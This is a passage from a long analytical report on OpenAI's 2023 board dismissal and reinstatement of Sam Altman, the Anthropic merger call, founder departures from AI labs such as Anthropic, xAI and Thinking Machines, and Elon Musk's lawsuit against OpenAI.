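D'Angelo's company made an app called Poe, which let people use AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and he should probably leave the board. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's position as both customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner objected that the board had already agreed that directors should not be closely involved with a company that trained competing models, and D'Angelo's company did not train any. She thought Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become more active in governing the company.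 Their concerns may have been genuine, since Poe did send business to competitors, but if Toner was right, Altman had tried to remove a director for supervising him.

Toner's own dispute with Altman began in October 2023, when she co-authored a paper on AI safety. The paper described criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", ways for users to get around a model's safety rules, and presented Anthropic's approach more favorably. Altman told her he was concerned about the content at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI. This was a reasonable objection. Sutskever thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he once told Altman that he supported asking Toner to leave.

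The disagreement became more serious because Altman then allegedly tried to push Toner out. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that he "started lying to other board members" to do so. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) described trial evidence that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley, another director, thought Toner should resign. McCauley denied ever having said so.

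If McCauley was right, Altman had tried to change who sat on the board that supervised him by misrepresenting one director's opinion to another. Any board would have good reason to treat that as serious. It would also have made McCauley personally angry and given Toner a strong interest in removing Altman before he removed her. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these motives mattered, because a director with no personal feelings would have relied on the same incident.

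Sutskever's grievance was about his authority as chief scientist. He wrote in the memo that Altman had undermined him and set him against Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever considered this lying. Altman's conduct also threatened Sutskever's position, and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist in 2024. Someone who feared losing influence to a colleague might interpret an evasive answer as a deliberate lie. As far as his testimony shows, Sutskever didn't ask Pachocki for his account.

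Personal loyalty among the four directors can't explain the vote. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken to Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and only weeks earlier he had supported Toner's removal from the board. Directors who were not close, and who disagreed about Toner's paper, had all stopped trusting Altman, so shared dislike is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, they had also seen some of the same screenshots from the same source.

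Distrust more clearly affected how the directors removed Altman. According to Field and Lopatto, the directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side, obtain the two men's personnel files, or consult Microsoft or other investors. They feared that Altman would prevent a vote if he heard of the discussions, and they had some reason to, because he had tried to remove D'Angelo and Toner. But the secrecy kept him from correcting any mistakes in a memo that its author had not checked. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

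### The call with Anthropic

Over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have run OpenAI. Accounts differ on who approached whom first and how much support the idea had. According to two unnamed people cited in *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (Dastin and Dugar, 2023), the board approached Amodei, who declined both the job and the merger.

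Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He remembered Toner telling the other directors about a merger proposal, followed by a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He said the Anthropic participants were excited but mentioned practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was very unhappy about the proposal because he didn't want the companies to merge.

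After the deposition came out, Toner wrote in a public post, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*). She also disputed Sutskever's memory that the other directors were supportive.

| Account | First approach | Support for a merger | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastin and Dugar | The board approached Amodei | Not stated | Unnamed sources, within days |
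| Sutskever | Did not know | Other directors "a lot more supportive" than he was, Toner most of all | Sworn, almost two years later |
| Toner's post | Someone other than Toner arranged the call | Denied that the other directors were supportive | Public statement, not sworn |
| Toner's testimony | Not stated | "An option worth considering" among difficult ones | Sworn |

Toner's two statements are compatible, since a director can think a merger is worth discussing without supporting it. Sutskever may have mistaken her willingness to discuss it for enthusiasm, particularly as he was strongly opposed. Messages or phone records from that weekend would be better evidence than anyone's memory of who approached whom first. The public knows Amodei's side mainly through unnamed sources, who gave his answer but little detail about his reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about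 possible merger* reports that he declined the job because of his position at Anthropic.

During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy suggested a personal link between Toner and Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's association with that organisation, his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and her relationship to Dario. Sutskever confirmed the family relationships but said he had only "vague knowledge" that Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy.

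Toner's professional links to people close to Anthropic's leaders probably made it easier for the two sides to arrange a call at short notice, whoever did so. They don't show that she was friends with either Amodei, owed them anything, or wanted to remove Altman for their benefit. Her former employer's founder was married to one of Anthropic's founders, which is a much weaker tie than her own friendship or marriage would have been.

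The directors' actions also make it unlikely that they had planned beforehand to hand OpenAI to Anthropic. The document they signed on 16 November named Murati as interim chief executive. Sutskever, whose vote they needed, opposed the merger as soon as he heard of it. After Amodei declined, the board approached Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI, according to The Decoder. It then chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

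Even a board with no links to Anthropic would have had good reasons to call Amodei. He had led research at OpenAI, knew many of its staff and ran its most prominent start-up rival. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board raised the merger as part of its effort to persuade him to take the job. Amodei could hardly have run both companies while they competed, so a merger was natural to discuss. Shared views about safety probably made him more attractive to Toner and McCauley, but such views are relevant to choosing a leader for an organisation with OpenAI's mission.

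### Why the directors lost

The directors who voted to dismiss Altman lacked the support to keep him out. They refused to explain their decision in detail, and Murati, whom they were relying on to lead the company, soon worked to reverse it.

Toner testified that Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner compared Murati to someone checking the direction of the wind without realising that "she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have done much to legitimize the decision herself by telling her team that her complaints had influenced the directors.

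Murati gave a different explanation. She had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, thought they "had not followed a process that could be trusted", and believed OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her conduct that weekend fits this account. She exchanged 78 texts with Altman over 14 hours, mostly about whether he could return, and told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the choice of Shear. She had complained about Altman as a manager but had not asked the board to dismiss him, so she was not necessarily betraying the directors or suddenly changing loyalties when she supported his return.

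McCauley testified that directors heard secondhand reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and saying there had been "an evil coup". Because the board had published so little, employees had few facts to judge that description by.

By Monday 20 November, nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to quit. More than 750, with Murati listed first, eventually signed a letter saying they might join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. They criticised how the board had dismissed Altman and said this had jeopardised OpenAI's work and mission.

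Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made the staff's threat to leave much more credible, because they could go together and still have jobs. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI. He also testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new competitor and to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI's work, and that commercial interest is enough to explain the offer, whether or not Nadella and Altman were friends.

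Employees also had a lot of money at stake. During the talks with Microsoft, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. The lower figure averages more than $30 million for each of 750 people, although some employees certainly held far more than others. OpenAI was also preparing to let staff sell shares to investors, and a collapse would have endangered that sale, which later went ahead.

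Many employees publicly expressed loyalty to Altman and each other, posting hearts and the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But signing the letter was the best way to protect their shares, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many were personally loyal to him. Some may have signed mainly because their colleagues had, and nobody learned how many would have left.

Sutskever signed as well. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and that he was not worried about losing his shares. His stake was worth about $4 billion, so that denial should be treated with caution. But he already owned the shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, and the risk to their value had not stopped him then. He may have underestimated that risk, because he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

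After Sutskever reversed his position, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one, because Altman and Brockman were off the board. But they had lost the co-founder who had written the case against Altman, just when they needed someone the researchers respected to defend it.

The remaining directors also disagreed with OpenAI's executives about what the board was supposed to protect. Sutskever recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting this happen could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board can defend that position because its duty is to a purpose, not to the company's survival. But it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam*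 (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her, which she described as intimidation.

Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* that talks about Altman's return had stalled on Sunday over his role and the board's membership. The eventual agreement kept D'Angelo on the board and added Taylor, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not immediately get his seat back.

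### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. When OpenAI announced the results in March 2024, it said the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It concluded that the removal resulted from a breakdown in the board's relationship with Altman and a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board expressed confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

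The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's testimony, since several of her six incidents involved safety reviews. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman told them about the reviews, not to the models themselves. "Loss of trust" could mean that the directors had come to dislike Altman or that they had caught him giving them false information. Readers would need the underlying evidence to tell which the investigators meant.

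McCauley doubted that Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman because the two men had known each other for a long time. OpenAI classes Taylor as independent, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Zilis complained that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The forum comment *An OA update* also criticized the investigators for not offering witnesses confidentiality and for looking only at the dismissal, but these claims were secondhand. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the announced results from Musk's lawsuit, so the jury never heard them.

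### Would a less personal process have changed the outcome?

Directors without personal grievances would probably still have taken some action against Altman. The start-up fund, the release of ChatGPT and the alleged false statement about McCauley would have worried any board that took its duties seriously. It is less certain that they would have dismissed him. They might have warned him, appointed a stronger chair or required the safety board to report to them directly. WilmerHale's summary suggests that either dismissal or a milder response would have been reasonable.

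The timing would probably have been different. If friendships on the board deterred Sutskever in 2022, a more detached board might have heard his concerns then, when OpenAI was smaller and Microsoft had not yet agreed to invest another $10 billion. If the directors had begun a proper inquiry in autumn 2023, it would have taken months, as the WilmerHale review did, lasting until March.

A better process would have done the most to make the dismissal last. The directors could have put Altman on paid leave while an outside firm interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and the other people named in the memo. They could have found out beforehand whether Murati would defend a dismissal, and given employees and Microsoft a written explanation. Verifying the evidence might also have kept Sutskever on their side.

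If the board had held a fair inquiry before acting, Altman would have used the extra time to organise his supporters, as the directors feared. He did so within a weekend anyway, so secrecy gained the board little. But a fair inquiry would not have removed the financial pressure on employees or Microsoft's interest in keeping the team together. If it had produced only the evidence now public, Altman might well have kept his job, perhaps under closer supervision than before.

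## Do broken relationships explain why founders leave and start rival labs?

A broken relationship explains why someone started a rival lab only if strategy, ambition and money would not have led them to do it anyway. Founders and senior researchers who lose trust in a colleague can leave rather than try to dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors did with Altman in 2023, and AI investors are usually willing to fund what they do next. People who had left OpenAI started both Anthropic and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with a friend.

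### Musk, Page and the start of OpenAI

Musk told the jury in April 2026 that he and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had been "very close friends" who talked for hours about AI safety, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*. He said that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" Musk testified, as quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

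This is Musk's memory of a private conversation about eleven years earlier. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and frequent retelling tends to make a memory neater. Musk also told it in a lawsuit where it helped him appear as the founder who cared about safety.

An email from May 2015 points to a different origin. Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it might be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, which he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. Altman proposed the project as a response to Google's position, and his email didn't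 mention how Page had treated Musk.

The friendship also seems to have ended because of OpenAI, not the other way round. Musk testified that Page "refused to speak to me ever again" after he recruited Sutskever, who had worked at Google, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. By Musk's account, he and Page were still on speaking terms while he was recruiting for OpenAI. Their earlier disagreement, about whether human survival should take priority over machine intelligence, included an insult but was mainly task conflict.

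Musk had broader reasons to want a competitor to Google. He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and that he had also taken his fears to President Obama in 2015. Anyone who believed that one careless company was far ahead would have had a motive to fund an alternative, even if the company's co-founder had never been rude to them.

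The quarrel might still have affected the kind of organisation OpenAI became. Musk told the jury that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided it was an open-source nonprofit. But before OpenAI launched, he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. Either he had not yet settled on a nonprofit alone, or he later simplified the story.

Musk's distrust of Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind until August 2026, is better documented, but the evidence comes from after the founding. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. This distrust was partly a judgement of Hassabis's character, and it may have kept Musk donating. But Musk was also worried that DeepMind was the leading lab and that Google owned it, and both would have been true even if he had trusted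 Hassabis.

Altman would probably have started some kind of AI lab even if Musk and Page hadn't argued, though it might have been smaller. Musk promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, says he recruited Sutskever, and testified that he was the only founder whose calls Satya Nadella would answer. If the argument with Page made Musk more generous, it affected OpenAI's early funding and staff more than whether OpenAI existed.

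### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei left his job as OpenAI's vice-president of research in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with six other former employees. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, he said there was no point in arguing with someone when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", according to Business Today (2026). He thought it better for each side to build its own company. He also cited concerns about safety and governance.

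Amodei gave a task conflict and a relationship conflict as reasons in the same sentence, and he didn't say whether either alone would have been enough. Later reporting puts more weight on the relationship conflict. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated the split, and several outlets have repeated its findings, which rest largely on private recollections rather than sworn evidence.

The investigation starts with Brockman's friendship with Daniela Amodei. They had worked together at Stripe, a payments company, and he spent time at the San Francisco house she shared with her brother, Dario. In 2015 he tried to recruit Dario for OpenAI's founding team, without success. According to the account in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, the tension between the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic began at that house in 2016, when Dario was still working at Google.

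By 2020 the Amodeis and Altman were shouting at each other. Altman reportedly called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, adds that someone then brought in another executive, who denied knowing about the claim. Altman denied making the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. Hvylya also mentions a bitter fight over OpenAI's main language model project and says the general tensions were about credit, control and trust.

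Dario Amodei then reportedly said he would stay only if he could report directly to the board and never had to work with Brockman again. He got neither, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*.

If those were his terms, they matter more than the shouting. Neither condition was explicitly about safety research or the pace of development. If Amodei would have stayed on those terms, his objection to OpenAI's strategy was not enough on its own to make him leave. But a research chief who answers only to the board can overrule a chief executive on safety, so asking to report to the board could have been a way to settle the disagreement about strategy. People also sometimes set conditions they expect the other side to refuse, so they can leave with a clear conscience.

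The summaries differ on what the investigation proved. Hvylya emphasises "years of escalating personal conflicts" alongside safety concerns. eWeek recounts the same quarrels but concludes that the split was ultimately about whether to prioritise safety or speed. Either summary alone gives a firmer answer than the evidence supports.

Sutskever, McCauley and Murati made similar complaints about how Altman dealt with colleagues before his dismissal in 2023. Their complaints make the conference-room story more believable, although Altman denies trying to deceive the board. But their accounts aren't fully independent of the Amodeis', because several of these people worked together for years and probably heard each other's stories.

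People at OpenAI also had plenty to disagree about besides each other's behavior. The group left less than two years after OpenAI moved its staff into a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Money is a weaker explanation for their departure. Each co-founder's shares in Anthropic are now worth more than $20 billion, according to Forbes figures cited in The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), but in early 2021 they were giving up jobs at an established lab for a company with no product.

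Personal conflict probably determined when Amodei left, and perhaps whether he left at all, but that doesn't mean it distorted his judgment. If Altman behaved as the Amodeis believed, someone with no feelings about him who had watched the same conduct might also have left. The condition about Brockman is more likely to be a case of distortion, because a view about AI safety doesn't easily explain a refusal ever to work with one particular colleague. Amodei may have had professional reasons for it, though, that the summaries don't record.

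A quarrel among four executives also can't explain why about a dozen other employees went with the Amodeis. They could have stayed, or moved separately to Google. They more likely went because they trusted Dario and Daniela or agreed with them about safety. Anthropic's founding therefore depended on good relationships at OpenAI as well as broken ones.

### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

Murati left OpenAI in 2024, saying she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman in 2023, but she had wanted him to remain chief executive and stayed for most of a year after he returned, which weakens the case that her departure was a delayed result of that fight. She then founded Thinking Machines with Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and others who had worked at OpenAI. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion,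 according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026).

On 14 January 2026 Murati announced that her start-up had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer. About an hour later Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher at the start-up. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), she wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks".

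The two companies gave conflicting explanations. Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a person who spoke to The Information. Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday.

*The Wall Street Journal* later gave a longer account, summarised in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*. Two days before the dismissal, Zoph and two others asked Murati to give Zoph more power over decisions, and she responded by asking why he had not been doing his job. Unnamed sources said she had learned the previous summer that he was in a relationship with a junior colleague who did not report to him. They said he denied it at first and that both people later confirmed it. He took a break and returned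 in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities.

The claims about his departure come from different people and differ in strength.

| Claim | Who made it | Reply or counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical conduct | Murati, in remarks to staff that unnamed people passed on | Zoph said the company never gave him this reason. Simo wrote: "We do not share these concerns." |
| Poor performance | Murati, according to unnamed sources | Zoph said the company never gave him this reason either. He said he had worked on several projects, had taken time off for personal reasons, and that managers often return to technical work. |
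| A relationship with a junior colleague | Unnamed sources | The same sources said Zoph denied it at first and later confirmed it. |
| Sharing confidential information with competitors | An unnamed source close to Thinking Machines, speaking to *Wired* | *Wired* could not verify it with Zoph. Simo's memo rejected Murati's concerns in general terms. |
| Dismissal because he planned to leave | Zoph, supported by Simo's memo | Murati told staff that the reason was his conduct. |

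Zoph called any suggestion that the company had cited misconduct or performance to him "false and defamatory". Taken literally, his statement concerns what Murati told him. She could have had these reasons and given them to the staff but not to him, in which case both accounts of their conversation would be accurate.

The allegation about confidential information is the weakest, because it comes from a single unnamed person on one side of the dispute. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer whose former firm has invested in Thinking Machines, suggested in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab* that it might refer to little more than Zoph telling OpenAI he was willing to leave, but he labelled this as speculation. OpenAI's support for Zoph isn't strong evidence in his favour either, because the company had spent weeks recruiting him and had an interest in defending its choice.

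The office relationship probably wasn't the immediate cause of the dismissal. The sources themselves say Murati had known about it for about half a year and kept her technology chief. In January he challenged her over who should make decisions and, according to Simo, told her he might leave. Most chief executives would worry about a technology chief who had been talking to a competitor for weeks, and would want to cut off his access quickly. Murati could have dismissed him for that reason without any personal hostility.

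The relationship may still have triggered the events. Zoph could have started looking for another job if he lost authority because of it, or if he lost Murati's trust by first denying it. Siegler noted reports that Zoph had also talked to Meta. But concealing a relationship from a chief executive would damage trust at any company, and a boss with no personal feelings might have reacted the same way. The Independent's account doesn't suggest that Zoph favoured the colleague in any decision.

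Some observers thought Altman was involved in the hiring. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup* discussed it alongside Murati's part in his removal in 2023 and suggested that the competition for staff was becoming personal. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that Simo might have wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike founders leaving. That would be an aggressive commercial tactic, but it would not require a grudge. OpenAI had also employed all three men before and knew what they could do. A few months earlier, Meta had hired Andrew Tulloch, another of the start-up's co-founders, although the leaders of those two companies had no comparable history.

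### What happened next

At least two more researchers left Thinking Machines within days, one of them for OpenAI. Murati appointed Soumith Chintala as chief technology officer. The company lost several senior people in the split, but in July it still released a large model, its first trained from scratch, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

Zoph ran sales to businesses during his second period at OpenAI and left on 19 June, after five months. OpenAI gave no public reason, and WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) cautioned against treating the January allegations as the explanation. Simo stepped down in early July (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). In August Google confirmed that it had hired Zoph as a vice-president of research to work on Gemini, its main family of models (杨, 2026,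 *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力 Gemini 研发*, on the Chinese news site DoNews).

OpenAI and Google, two of the world's largest AI developers, were willing to hire Zoph after Murati accused him of misconduct. They didn't consider the accusation disqualifying, but that doesn't show whether it was true. His later moves make the breach with Murati look less important as an explanation of his career. He left OpenAI soon after joining, and Google, where he had worked from 2016, wanted his experience with training models.

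### How many co-founders have stayed

The main labs have kept very different shares of their founders. The figures below come from different dates, and companies use the term "co-founder" inconsistently.

| Lab | Founded | Co-founders who had left | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | None of 7 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2 of the 4 who negotiated its future in 2017 (Musk and Sutskever) | August 2026 |
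| xAI | 2023 | All 11 apart from Musk | March 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | 3, or half (Tulloch, Zoph and Metz) | January 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | At least 1 (Daniel Gross) | January 2026 |

Safe Superintelligence is the company Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI. Gross, one of his co-founders, went to Meta.

Half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the last two of Musk's eleven co-founders left in March, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have stayed, although the company is older and they have had more time to fall out. This contrast is too large to be chance. If each co-founder at the two companies had independently had an even chance of leaving, the probability of all seven staying at Anthropic would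 have been 1 in 128, and the probability of all eleven leaving xAI would have been about 1 in 2,000.

So something about each company must have affected several founders at once, but it may not have been their relationships with each other. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and a takeover often makes founders reconsider their jobs. In March, Musk said xAI "was not built right first time around" and would be rebuilt (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). Some founders may have left because he no longer wanted the team they had built, and others may have followed colleagues out.

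At least one founder left because of illness rather than a quarrel or a job offer. Greg Yang stepped back from xAI in January to recover and remained an informal adviser, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). A simple count of departures would still include him among the founders who left Musk.

Anthropic keeping all its founders doesn't prove that they get along, either. They had already worked together at OpenAI and chosen each other, which probably ruled out the worst matches before the company began. Their shares also became extremely valuable, and people can put up with a colleague they dislike when the company is doing well.

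### Quarrels and large job offers

A founder may leave after falling out with colleagues, but a contented founder may also leave after receiving an enormous offer, so a departure alone is almost no evidence of its cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of founders leave within a year of a serious quarrel and 50 per cent within a year of such an offer. An observer who first thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that a founder had left, should move only to odds of six to five in favour of a quarrel.

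The offers are large enough to matter, with Meta's reportedly reaching hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases more than a billion. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta have also offered shares that staff can sell within months, whereas a start-up's shares may never be worth anything. The former OpenAI researcher they cite, who was in contact with employees at Thinking Machines, thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".

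The same article also gives reasons unrelated to quarrels or pay. Young labs may struggle to get enough chips for their research, and researchers who want to see their work in a product may tire of waiting. The former researcher mentioned frustration at Thinking Machines over its unclear product plans, although these problems had apparently eased by January. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz joined the product side of OpenAI instead of its research division, which fits the explanation that they wanted to see their work in a product.

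Quarrels and job offers can also reinforce each other. Recruiters look for people who are unhappy, and someone with a better job waiting has less reason to tolerate a difficult colleague. At Thinking Machines, Zoph's role was reduced before the talks with OpenAI, and the meeting at which he asked for more power probably took place during them. If either a better relationship or a worse offer would have kept him there, then the bad relationship and the good offer were both necessary for his departure, and neither can be singled out as the real cause.

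Public statements seldom show whether a relationship broke down, because nearly everyone leaves politely. Brad Lightcap, who had run OpenAI's finances and later its operations, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to "start something new" and believed in OpenAI "more than ever". He may have been leaving on good terms to start a company. But Murati's farewell in 2024 was polite too, and she later testified that she couldn't trust what Altman told her.

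Two former employees told Forlini that many OpenAI staff, including some outside the leadership, had made around $10 million by selling shares back to the company. That much money removes one of the main reasons for staying in a job, so even a mild disagreement might now make someone leave.

Where people go is slightly more informative. Amodei left an established lab for one that did not yet exist, so a better salary is an unlikely explanation. Someone who moves from a start-up to a richer company could be escaping a colleague, seeking higher pay, or both. To tell which, an outsider would need to know when the first serious quarrel happened, when the new employer first approached, and the terms of the offer and any counter-offer. It would also help to know whether colleagues with similar offers but no quarrel stayed.

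Whether a founder left because of a broken relationship is not usually publicly known. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recruited co-founders of both OpenAI and xAI by July 2026. Anthropic was then worth nearly $1 trillion and about to go public, which would have attracted even people who were on good terms with everyone they were leaving.

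## Was Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI driven by principle, rivalry or grievance?

Elon Musk said he was suing OpenAI to defend a charity that its other founders had stolen. OpenAI said he was attacking it as a competitor because he regretted leaving. The court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, and it did not rule on either account.

### The claims

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. The law can require people who accept money for a stated charitable purpose to use it only for that purpose. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, argued that his early exchanges with Altman and Brockman created such a trust and that they broke it by turning a nonprofit lab into a business. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, describes the alleged breach as a restructuring that ended the nonprofit board's sole control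 of the for-profit company. OpenAI replied that it never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that his donations came without conditions.

Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and Brockman had gained wealth they had no right to keep. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust through its investments. Someone who helps with a breach can be liable for the main wrongdoer's conduct as well as their own.

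These claims remained from a much larger case. Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, arguing that a 2015 email exchange, a blog post and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation together formed a contract. He withdrew that suit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and gave no explanation, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims. Two months later he sued in federal court with new lawyers. Zilis and xAI joined him as plaintiffs, and the case grew to 26 claims, including antitrust violations and racketeering. By April 2026, four claims against OpenAI remained for trial. Two of these alleged fraud, but the verdict covered only the claims about the charitable trust, unjust enrichment and Microsoft's alleged help.

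### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Their advisory verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed all the remaining claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jurors decided whether a charitable trust had existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unfairly.

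The jurors considered the deadline first because the verdict form required it. Both sides had agreed to the form in advance, according to The Ringer (2026). Goldman reports that the limit was three years, which puts the cut-off in 2021 whether one counts back from the state suit or the federal one. Musk testified that he realised in three phases that OpenAI was becoming commercial, the last starting around 2022. The jurors evidently thought he could have sued earlier.

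The verdict does not establish Musk's motives, because they had no bearing on the deadline, which depended on when he could have sued. His motives mattered at the trial mainly because they affected whether the jurors should believe him. In a March order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" and said his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue.

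Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported his claim that the decision would create a precedent "to loot charities". That overstates the decision's effect, since a finding that one donor sued too late doesn't make looting a charity lawful. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

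### Evidence of principle

The best evidence that Musk cared about the nonprofit is a private exchange from before he founded xAI. In 2022 he told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation felt like a "bait and switch". Altman answered, "I agree it feels bad," and pointed out that Musk had declined the equity OpenAI offered him. Gold reports in *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown* that Musk's lawyers presented these messages at trial. The messages show that Musk had this complaint before he sued, but they are consistent with both concern for the charity and a feeling that he had been personally cheated.

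Critics with nothing to gain from OpenAI's failure, such as the campaign Not For Private Gain, shared some of Musk's concerns. Amelia Martella, who directs a corporate law centre at Fordham University, told Fortune (2025) that she did not necessarily disagree with him that a for-profit OpenAI was "probably not good for humanity". She also thought he probably wanted to control all the successful AI companies, so he had "a mixed motive for sure".

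Three weeks before the trial, Musk promised not to take any money for himself. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would ask the judge for five orders if he won:

- OpenAI must honour its founding commitments to safety and open research, and the court would supervise any product release or fundraising that affected them.
- Altman must leave the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman must give up their posts at the company.
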